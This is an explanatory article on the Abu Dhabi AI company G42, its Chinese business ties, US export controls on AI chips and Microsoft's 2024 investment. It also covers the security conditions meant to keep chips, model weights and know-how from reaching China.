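# G42's Chinese ties and US fears that AI technology would reach China

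## G42, its Chinese partners and the first US warnings, up to November 2023

Group 42 Holding, known as G42, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In its first five years, G42 worked with both American and Chinese technology companies, including the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. US officials and members of Congress came to fear that the chips, AI models and expertise that American companies shared with G42 would end up in China. The dispute became public in November 2023, and a congressional letter followed in January 2024. G42 then sold its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. In July 2026, a new US rule let G42 receive advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models,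 without a licence until April 2027.

### Ownership and leadership

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to a December 2023 review of its corporate records by the news site The Wire China. He is its controlling shareholder and a brother of the UAE's president. He also chairs ADQ, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, the Gulf business site AGBI reported. Mubadala, another of those funds, invested an undisclosed sum in G42, and its chief executive sits on the company's board. The American private equity firm Silver Lake (2021) announced a "substantial investment" in April 2021, and its co-chief executive, Egon Durban, became a director. Silver Lake did not disclose the terms, but The Wall Street Journal put the sum at about $800 million. G42 therefore had American part-owners but answered to the head of Emirati national security, and US officials could not easily judge the company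 separately from the state.

Peng Xiao has been G42's chief executive since 2018. He studied in Hawaii and Washington and was chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company, from 1999 to 2014, according to Asia Times. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. According to Reuters, DarkMatter recruited people who had worked for US intelligence, and the system they built for it later served for spying on the Emirati government's opponents. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The Wire China connects Xiao and G42 with the creation of the messaging app ToTok, which was built on technology from a Beijing company. The New York Times had reported that the Emirati government used ToTok to spy on its users.

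The UAE wanted technology from both the United States and China because it was trying to build an economy that could outlast oil. Its cabinet approved a national AI strategy in 2019, and officials want AI to supply 20 percent of non-oil output by 2031. Officials told US researchers who visited in late 2024 that American chips and models were the best available, but that the country had to get advanced technology from somewhere, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. China was also the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, and one government strategist called a complete break with it "anathema". The officials' candour about China is the more credible part of their account, because by then they had every reason to present the UAE as a loyal American partner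 and their government had paid some of the researchers' travel costs. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) says that American reluctance to supply the UAE had also pushed the country towards Chinese suppliers.

By autumn 2023 G42 was quickly expanding its work with American companies. It had agreements with Microsoft. In July it launched a supercomputer in California with the chipmaker Cerebras, and on 18 October it announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy OpenAI's models in the region.

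### The Chinese partnerships

The Huawei connection is older than G42. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015, with Xiao as executive director, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Huawei to develop "smart city" and public safety technology. G42 later bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei. A G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the Chinese hardware the company had scrapped, including Huawei's, was worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. US officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its equipment exposes customers to Chinese espionage. Huawei has long denied this (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

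In 2020, G42 set up a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi's Masdar City with BGI, a genomics group from Shenzhen. G42 also ran a vaccine trial that year with the Chinese state drugmaker Sinopharm, and the two formed a joint venture to manufacture the vaccine for the Middle East. The American worry about BGI concerned genetic data. Critics had accused the group of trying to collect genetic and biometric information on US citizens through COVID-19 tests donated to Nevada. In March 2023, the US government sanctioned three BGI units.

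G42 also invested in China. In 2019 it bought stakes in HeyGears, a 3D-printing company in Guangzhou where Xiao became vice chairman, and Jollychic, an online retailer aimed at the Middle East. Its $10 billion investment fund, 42X, opened a Shanghai office under a former executive of the retailer JD.com. In 2023 the fund took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 said soon afterwards that it had sold the stake. A minority shareholding sends money to China rather than chips or software, but this one gave American critics an easy way to judge where G42's interests lay.

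The staff links are harder to assess. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran its two Chinese subsidiaries. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance of Uyghurs. The chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data-analysis business, had worked with Xiao's earlier employers. Presight, which sells to police forces and governments, had also agreed to cooperate on AI with the Singapore arm of the Chinese firm Tongdun. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that has studied G42, told The Wire China that any partnership giving the company capabilities or data "deserves scrutiny", because Emirati intelligence might use them too.

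American suspicion of G42 also stemmed from reports of Chinese military activity in the UAE. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* cites two former US officials who said US agencies had concluded around 2020 that Chinese soldiers were present at a base in Abu Dhabi. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported Chinese construction of a military port nearby. Neither account involved G42, but both affected how much officials in Washington trusted the UAE government, which backed the company.

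### How the US controlled chips in 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls, mainly through licences. An exporter may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it.

Some export controls depend on who the recipient is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. An exporter needs a licence whenever a listed organisation is party to a transaction, and most of the usual exemptions do not apply, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). The list restricts what a listed organisation can receive, so it did not stop an Emirati company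 from buying Huawei's servers. G42 itself was not on the list.

US chip export controls depend on the type of chip and its destination. In 2022 US officials told the chipmaker Nvidia to stop exporting its A100 and H100 processors to China, and in October BIS issued a general rule controlling exports of chips of that class to China and Macau. The stated aim was to keep China from using AI and supercomputers to design weapons, plan military operations and extend surveillance.

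A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) classified chips by "total processing performance", a score that combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The strictest category covered chips scoring 4,800 or more, as well as data-centre chips scoring at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the score relative to the chip's area, reached 5.92. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise match a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones.

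The Gulf came under these controls in two steps. On 28 August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries, Reuters and other outlets reported. The rewritten rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries. The list published by Mondaq includes all six Gulf monarchies. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the UAE as an example of the countries that BIS added because of a heightened risk of diversion to China.

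BIS would review licence applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval, and those for China with a presumption of denial. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi did not get the presumption of approval, because the rule went by where the parent had its headquarters. BIS said it wanted to make it harder to pass chips on to China through other countries, especially those whose companies and researchers already worked with Chinese partners on AI. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

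### Four routes from a data centre to China

Diversion is the transfer of an exported item to a user or country that the exporting government did not approve. The owner of a data centre has physical custody of its chips and can resell, lend or ship them onward once the American seller can no longer track them. An inspector can detect this by counting the chips, if the licence or contract includes a right to inspect.

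A customer elsewhere can rent chips over a network without having them shipped, sending in data and receiving the results, which may include a finished AI model. The data centre's owner decides who gets an account and how closely to check who is behind it. A Chinese laboratory could use a front company to train a model on chips that never left Abu Dhabi. The 2023 controls dealt mainly with the movement and ownership of chips, and BIS was still seeking comments from cloud companies on whether to make them verify their customers.

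The models themselves are at risk of being copied. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. When an American developer serves its model from a foreign data centre, the weights are stored on machines there, where a dishonest administrator or a network intruder could copy them. Emirati law adds to the pressure to host models locally because some data, such as health data, must generally stay in the country for processing. The CSIS researchers warned that ordinary commercial security, in the UAE or in the United States, guards mainly against criminals and may not withstand an attack by a state. The victim might not notice the theft, because the original weights would still be in place.

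Technical knowledge can spread through staff, joint research and software. A company that builds large data centres employs engineers who learn, partly from their American suppliers, how to join thousands of chips into one machine and keep it running. They can take that knowledge to a new employer or share it with a research partner, and customs checks would not detect the transfer. G42's links with Chinese firms made such a transfer plausible but did not show that one had happened. Hiring an executive from Yitu, for instance, brings expertise into G42, not out of it. US intelligence from 2022 did concern a transfer of technology from G42 to Huawei, but it became public only in 2025.

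### The New York Times report and G42's answer

On 27 November 2023, ten days after the new chip rule took effect, The New York Times published an investigation of G42 based largely on unnamed officials. *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, reports that US officials feared advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Tahnoon during a visit. CIA director William Burns and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had taken part in further talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi. The administration had urged G42 to cut its Chinese ties, and officials had brought up the possibility of sanctions.

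The most serious claims about G42 rested on classified material. Two officials familiar with intelligence reports said the reports contained warnings that G42's Chinese partnerships could deliver the genetic data of millions of Americans and others to the Chinese government. The officials offered no public evidence that this had happened. The CIA had also written a classified profile of Xiao, but the newspaper did not learn its conclusions. In 2023 the agency sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to assess G42's leadership, security and Chinese links, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

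G42 confirmed part of the account. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told The New York Times that the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure, and that in 2023 it had turned to Cerebras, Nvidia and other American firms. It was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier" whose equipment included Chinese hardware. He said that G42 complied fully with regulations. That may well have been true, but American officials mostly feared what G42 might do later or fail to prevent.

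China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Xiao addressed the New York Times report at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 29 November (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). He said he had seen the article but not finished it, and confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati. He said G42 made sure that no sensitive information leaked from its data-centre link in the United States, and that it was accountable for any data American partners shared. But once data or models reach a client, he said, "you don't have that type of control anymore".

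## The House committee's letter and the sale of Chinese holdings, December 2023 to July 2024

About a week after the Abu Dhabi conference, Xiao announced that G42 would stop buying hardware from Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, in remarks Confino reported on 7 December 2023. G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei and wind down dealings with other Chinese partners that might pose a security risk. Xiao said US officials and partners had given him the impression that the company had to be "very cautious". He also played down the loss of Chinese suppliers and partners, saying Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI.

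The public did not yet know that G42 had negotiated this change with the US government. Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the talks in *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China*, using accounts from unnamed people familiar with them. In the summer of 2023, officials led by BIS told G42's executives to choose between the United States and China. Xiao, Tahnoon, the Emirati ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba and G42's general counsel, Marty Edelman, took part in the negotiations that followed. By the end of the year, the two sides had an understanding that G42 would cut back its presence in China or face possible penalties. One source said G42 would in return keep access to American AI technology, including Nvidia's chips. BIS declined to comment, and a G42 spokesman said US officials had not threatened sanctions during the talks. Neither side published the terms, so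 outsiders could not check whether G42 later kept its promises.

In April 2024 G42's spokesman said that the company was still moving away from Chinese equipment "in a verifiable way", but did not say who would verify it. Removing Huawei's servers from a data centre eliminates one way for Huawei to spy on the work done there. It has little bearing on Washington's other fear, that the data centre's owner would let a Chinese customer use American chips.

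### Gallagher's letter

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). On 3 January 2024 he wrote to Raimondo, the commerce secretary, asking her department to investigate G42 and to consider adding it and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. The committee released the letter on 9 January. In his opening sentence Gallagher wrote that G42 "works extensively with" China's military, intelligence services and state-owned entities. He gave no source for that claim and did not go on to identify any contract between G42 and a Chinese military or intelligence body.

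Gallagher made his broadest accusation against Xiao personally. Citing "documents reviewed by the Committee", he wrote that Xiao ran or was affiliated with an "expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies. He said these companies developed technologies with both civilian and military uses, and materially supported human rights abuses and China's policy of putting civilian technology at the military's disposal. The committee did not release the documents with the letter. One example can be checked, since Gallagher credited The Wire China with the finding that Xiao was executive director of Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary. The finding shows that Xiao held a post in a Chinese company, but not whether any American product or code ever reached the Beijing office. Gallagher also noted that the State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms export law. The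 fines are public record and the firmest evidence in this part of the letter. However, they concern Americans who worked for an Emirati firm, and Gallagher cited no evidence that the results of their work reached China. He also wrote about DarkMatter as if it still existed, although it had broken up years earlier.

Gallagher argued that American export controls would weaken further if Huawei could obtain advanced hardware or cloud computing through G42, but he gave no instance of this happening. The trade G42 had acknowledged was in the opposite direction, with G42 buying Huawei equipment for its data centres. Engineers at a buyer and its supplier are in regular contact, however, which would make a transfer easier to arrange. Gallagher relied on the New York Times investigation for evidence of the companies' relationship, and he did not mention the still-secret 2022 intelligence about a transfer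 to Huawei.

The claim about BGI also depended on what G42 might do. Gallagher assumed that BGI already had Americans' genetic data and argued that G42's AI would supply the "much-needed analytical capacity" to exploit it. He cited an Associated Press report that US officials had warned Nevada not to use the donated tests, and a CNN report that BIS had sanctioned the BGI units because their genetic data might contribute to surveillance by the Chinese government. Both reports give good reasons to distrust BGI, but neither involves G42 analysing anything. Gallagher also wrote that BGI's American data covered "millions of pregnant women", but the headline of the Reuters investigation he cited refers to "millions of women" and does not call them American.

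The research ties were less direct. In June 2023 G42 had signed a research partnership with Petuum, an American AI company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. The Chinese internet company Tencent had been one of Petuum's main original investors, and it ran AI laboratories jointly with Huawei. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both held senior posts at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Gallagher wrote that the university had extensive relationships with Chinese universities that the US government restricts as military end-users. He quoted an article in Chinese state media in which the university's chairman hoped that it would become an example of cooperation between the two countries. Gallagher gave no references for this part of the letter. He asked BIS to find out whether G42 and Xiao were using these connections for "illicit technology transfer".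 Of these links, the one between the Abu Dhabi university and the Chinese universities deserved the closest look, because joint research is a direct way to pass on technical knowledge.

Gallagher came closest to describing an actual transfer when he wrote about Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to a Newsweek investigation that Gallagher cited, Zhu did research there for the US Defense Department while taking part in the Thousand Talents plan, a Chinese government recruitment programme. Zhu left in 2020 and set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with China's science ministry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the institute had recruited more than 30 foreign-trained scientists, many of them from Zhu's team at UCLA. If American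 know-how reached Beijing this way, it went directly from California. Gallagher linked G42 to Zhu through joint projects between Zhu and G42's research subsidiary, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, again relying on documents that only the committee had seen.

*Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the web page that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published with the release, said that a scientist linked to G42 "stole millions of dollars" of military-funded research from UCLA. Gallagher, the committee's chairman, had written that Zhu worked on the research while in the Chinese programme, but had not accused Zhu of theft.

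### What a listing would have done

Gallagher's evidence showed many connections to China but did not show any transfer of technology through G42. His request could still succeed, because a significant risk is enough for a listing. Ten of the 13 companies he named appear, from their names, to be in mainland China or Hong Kong. These include the 3D-printing firm HeyGears and five companies with DarkMatter in their names. The other three were the Inception Institute, Presight and the vaccine company Hayat BioTech.

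Restricting the ten Chinese companies would probably have cost American suppliers little, but restricting G42 itself would have cost them a good deal. Gallagher named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as companies with extensive commercial ties to the group, and he argued that their hardware and software were at "significant risk for diversion" to its Chinese affiliates. Advanced AI chips already required a licence, and listing G42 would have extended that requirement to ordinary servers, software and technical data. Microsoft would have needed permission for much of its routine business with G42.

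Blacklisting G42 would also have left the administration with much less leverage. G42 was giving up Chinese suppliers to keep its American ones, and it would have had much less reason to do so once American companies needed a licence to sell it almost anything. According to Bartenstein and colleagues, the State Department was among those who warned that a listing would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE.

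Gallagher asked Raimondo to explain by 2 February why any company on his list did not belong on the Entity List. Her department did not respond when The Washington Times (2024) asked for comment in January, and no reply to Gallagher appears to have become public. BIS did not add G42 to the Entity List, and the Commerce Department later authorised the company to buy advanced American chips. The department may have stayed silent because of the 2023 understanding. G42 had already promised BIS that it would leave China, and BIS could hardly list the company while it was keeping that promise.

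G42 answered on 11 January in its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*. The company "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It said partnerships with Chinese companies were standard practice in the industry, and that since 2022 it had followed a strategy "not to engage with Chinese companies".

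G42's own investments contradict the last of these claims as written. Its fund, 42XFund, bought shares in ByteDance from existing investors in late 2022 or early 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023), which relayed a Bloomberg report. In March 2023 the fund also joined a $300 million funding round for JD Industrials, part of the Chinese retailer JD.com. G42 may have meant that it had stopped choosing Chinese technology for its own systems, which would fit what it told The New York Times about its suppliers.

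### The sale of the Chinese investments

In February 2024 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China", but it would not discuss individual deals or the total value of its Chinese holdings. The newspaper's article, *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, cited two people with knowledge of the matter who said that the sale included the ByteDance shares. The usual figure of about $100 million for those shares is an estimate by PitchBook, a data provider. The fund did not identify a buyer in its announcement.

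Xiao repeated the claim on 12 February. "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested," he said in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024), adding that G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence there. He said it would instead invest in the United States and other Western markets. He mentioned Israel, Germany and Britain, and said G42 would expand its work with Cerebras, in which it had already invested.

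G42's executives presented the break with China as a business choice. Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer, called it "commercial and technological" in an interview summarised in EnterpriseAM's *G42 severed ties with China for commercial and technological reasons*. But Xiao had told the Financial Times in December that G42 could do little more with its Chinese partners if it wanted closer relations with its American ones. The business case for American suppliers was real but rested partly on the threat of losing them.

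Gallagher welcomed the sale on 10 February, saying he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. He added that no company in China is truly private, so any investment there helps to fund the Communist Party's abuses and military build-up. By that reasoning, the sale mattered because it stopped money from reaching China. It did not resolve his January questions about Huawei, BGI or the research ties, which did not depend on G42 owning Chinese shares.

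The committee later linked the two events, noting that G42 had announced its break with some Chinese entities after the committee's inquiry. Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) also described American pressure as partly successful, though it credited warnings from Sullivan and Raimondo as well. The letter cannot fully explain G42's retreat from China, because the company had agreed to it in 2023 and Xiao had said publicly that he was dropping Huawei a month before Gallagher wrote. The letter may have hastened the sale of the shares.

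### Lunate

On 8 July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund and planned to hire a small team to help run it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. A G42 subsidiary had managed the fund until then, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*.

Lunate, then about six months old, had started on New Year's Day with $50 billion under management and had since more than doubled that sum, according to The Circuit's *Lunate's $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse*. Bloomberg described it as a unit of International Holding Company (IHC), the UAE's largest listed conglomerate. Tahnoon chairs IHC, and his private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of it. Royal Group is also G42's parent company, so 42XFund had passed from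 one of Tahnoon's companies to another. G42 had set up the fund in 2022 with Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, which Tahnoon's ADQ had created.

In February 42XFund said it had sold everything it owned in China, but in July people familiar with the fund described it as holding Chinese stakes. They may have been describing investments it no longer had. Or the fund may have kept some shares, and G42 may have counted giving up the fund as a divestment. The fund does not publish its holdings. A G42 spokesman referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, whose representatives did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment.

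If Bloomberg's sources were right, the transfer meant that Xiao's company no longer managed Chinese investments and its staff had less reason to deal with Chinese firms. An American official who looked only at G42's own accounts would have seen fewer ties to China. But Tahnoon, with whom the Americans had negotiated directly, still had ultimate control and could profit from the Chinese shares while G42 bought American chips.

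At ByteDance's valuation of $220 billion, $100 million buys about 0.05 percent of the company, too little to give either side influence over the other. The Lunate transfer is more troubling, because if G42 regards a move within the family as a sale, it might interpret a ban on sharing American technology with Chinese partners just as narrowly. Bloomberg wrote that the move raised doubts about whether G42 was keeping to the "spirit" of its agreement with Washington. Outsiders did not know exactly what G42 had promised about Chinese assets, so they could not say whether it had broken the letter of that promise.

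*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats attacking the Trump family's business dealings with the UAE, says that reporting "suggests the firm attempted to obfuscate its ties to Beijing" by moving its holdings to a new investment firm. Its only source for the transfer is the Bloomberg article, which described who controlled the two companies but did not establish why the fund had moved.

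By July John Moolenaar had succeeded Gallagher as the committee's chairman. Two days after the Bloomberg report, he and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Sullivan. They said that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls (Moolenaar and McCaul 2024). This charge was more specific than most of Gallagher's, but they named none of the entities, cited no evidence and did not mention Lunate. They also noted that the UAE's president, whose government was not bound by G42's promises, had recently visited Beijing and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI there.

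Moolenaar and McCaul asked for a formal assessment by US intelligence agencies of G42's ties to the Chinese state, Communist Party and military. The assessment was also to cover the risk that American hardware, or intangibles such as research and engineering advances, would reach China through G42's new partnership with Microsoft. They wanted the results before any technology, services or research went to G42.

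## Microsoft's investment and its security conditions, April 2024 to March 2025

The partnership that Moolenaar and McCaul wanted examined began on 15 April 2024, when Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake of undisclosed size and a board seat for Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies planned to sell AI services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and to support a $1 billion fund to improve developers' AI skills. Raimondo had helped to broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024), and Microsoft stood to get much of its money back as G42 paid for Azure.

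G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that they had originally wanted a partnership, not capital. Microsoft's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plans for a huge data centre in Kenya, a project Microsoft joined in May. They hoped G42 would give Microsoft access to developing countries where Chinese firms such as Huawei were already building digital infrastructure. American technology might therefore spread well beyond Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt as possible destinations.

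### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

Microsoft and G42 put their security terms into an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds only the two companies despite its name. They consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it, and each company gives security assurances to its own government. But the governments made no direct agreement with each other on transfers of sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft would have the contractual claim, and the US government would have to rely on its export controls. Some later reports, including CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), therefore overstated the US government's position when they said that G42 had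 signed a national security agreement with the United States.

Neither company has published the agreement, and most public information about it comes from Microsoft. Its executives told Reuters that G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. US regulators had proposed a similar customer-checking rule but had not adopted it. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts. In November 2025, Microsoft said the agreement also required both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer and data protection. It said it had built a compliance system based on auditing standards, but it did not name an auditor or release any findings.

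Other terms are known only from press reports. According to Fast Company Middle East, the New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations. Microsoft's announcement did not mention Huawei, but Microsoft officials later told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had seen G42 removing and discarding the equipment. Semafor reported that G42 could not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

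The companies had not settled the terms for chips and model weights when they announced the deal. Smith described a second phase in which Microsoft might send both abroad, but he gave no firm date and said they still had to work out how to protect the weights. Raimondo said that the deal did not authorise any transfer of AI models or processors to G42. Chips already needed a licence, but no US regulation then restricted the export of AI models, so the main check on weights was Microsoft's wish to stay on good terms with Washington. Smith called the provisions for government approval "informal" and said that Raimondo made it clear when she approved or rejected something.

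Outsiders also do not know how large the penalties could be, how often anyone audits G42, or whether US officials see the results. These details matter because Microsoft enforces the agreement while also being G42's shareholder and supplier. If it punished G42, Microsoft could lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own stake.

### The argument in Washington

The Biden administration defended the deal mainly by arguing that it displaced Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, made this argument on 24 June 2024 in a discussion transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). He said that G42 had worked very closely with Huawei and that the United States had an interest in changing that. He called Microsoft's role as an alternative "generally a positive development".

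Chhabra said that after a long relationship with an untrusted supplier, it would take time to replace the infrastructure and personnel and to build confidence. The moderator asked how Washington could enforce a company's pledge to drop Huawei. Chhabra answered that officials would sometimes talk directly to the government concerned. In other cases, he said, an American vendor would demand assurances itself because it wanted to keep working with the US government. This gives Microsoft an incentive to watch G42 that partly offsets its interest in keeping a customer happy.

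Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that the deal could also keep Huawei out for good. Once the UAE depended on Microsoft's cloud and applications, they said, switching back would be too difficult. The researchers were sceptical because G42 had the resources to change platforms and was already designing its services to run on several makers' chips. Huawei's removal also cleared the way for Microsoft to put much more sensitive American technology into Emirati data centres, which worried Moolenaar and McCaul.

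In their July letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, the two chairmen said they shared the goal of limiting Chinese influence. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology during the first phase, but they wanted "significantly more robust national security guard rails" before Microsoft exported chips or model weights. Besides requesting the intelligence assessment, they asked officials to brief their committees on the safeguards and the underlying intelligence before approving the second phase. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), called this a request for a classified briefing.

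In a public reply, a White House National Security Council spokesperson said that the administration was in regular dialogue with lawmakers and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing it, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024). The quoted statement did not promise either the assessment or the briefing. Microsoft said that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain a "principal priority".

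Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the agreement and had adapted it to their suggestions. McCaul had complained in May that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could explain its contract to Congress, but only the government could share what US intelligence knew about G42.

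### The chips Microsoft shipped

The administration was divided over the exports. *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, described "deep ambivalence" about the G42 deal, as well as a broader review of Microsoft's licence applications by national security officials.

Press accounts differ on what the Commerce Department then approved. On 13 September 2024, *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (Albergotti, 2024) cited one person who said that the United States had approved the sale of Nvidia chips to G42 itself earlier that year. The order included a sizable number of H100s. Three months later, Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) cited two sources who said that the licence was for a facility that Microsoft operated in the UAE, and another source dated the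 approval to September. The reports may concern separate licences, or Albergotti's source may have been describing a site that G42 had built for Microsoft.

Axios' sources also said the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China or named on the Entity List. They said it barred anyone from using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the conditions.

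In November 2025 Microsoft said it had built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s under licences from the Biden administration. The actual number of chips was lower, because the total included H100s and H200s, each of which counts as more than one A100. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved shipments of Nvidia's newer GB300s equal to another 60,400 A100s, enough to bring Microsoft's total to nearly four times what it had accumulated under Biden.

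The Biden-era shipments were small compared with the companies' plans. Executives at G42 and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna told the CSIS researchers that the companies were building three sites for Microsoft with room for nearly 100,000 H100s. Even if an H100 counted as one A100, the chips Microsoft received under Biden would have filled only about a quarter of that space.

Microsoft controlled the chips it counted. It held the licences and called the sites "our datacenters". G42 was still waiting for its own licences when Smith spoke to Semafor in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). But G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, sold services built on Azure, so it helped to decide which customers used Microsoft's technology. G42 also owned 60 percent of Khazna. The Emirati state telecommunications company e& owned the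 rest, and had signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that included work on its data centres.

### Safeguards against the four routes to China

Physical diversion of chips was the easiest risk for Microsoft and the US government to guard against. According to G42 documents that CSIS researchers saw, the licence requirements included inspections, record-keeping and reports to BIS of any non-compliance. Microsoft also ran the facilities, so anyone who took a large number of chips would have to get them past the company. This protection would be weaker at a site that G42 operated alone.

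Remote access is harder to police. Both the agreement and the licence restrict Chinese customers from training models. Albergotti reported that G42 also monitored its data centres for changes in computing load that might mean a customer was building a dangerously large model. A front company could still pass the customer checks if it hid its owners well. A G42 executive complained to the CSIS researchers that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors. If so, the checks had some effect, but G42 also had a commercial reason to relax them.

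Another weakness of the reported bans is that they cover training, while Microsoft intended its Emirati sites mainly for running models that developers had already trained. Running models could also be useful to a Chinese military contractor. The licence's ban on access by Chinese personnel might prevent this, but Axios' sources described it as a ban on access to the facility and did not say whether it covered use over a network. Encryption could also hide a suspicious customer's work from American investigators. G42 representatives said that Core42's software kept foreign governments from reading customers' data even when those governments had a legal right to obtain it.

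Smith acknowledged that model weights were hard to protect. Operators could not encrypt them while a model was running, and he thought a technical solution was at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of the data centre with restricted entry. Albergotti's sources said that G42 already kept its computing equipment separate from cameras and cooling systems, barred Chinese nationals from working at the sites and hired US defence contractors to test its defences. These measures would make theft harder for an ordinary intruder or a planted employee. The CSIS researchers had doubts about commercial security, citing a RAND analysis that weights need much stronger protection than AI companies or cloud providers currently achieve. Quartz reported that US officials also worried about Microsoft's own cybersecurity failures.

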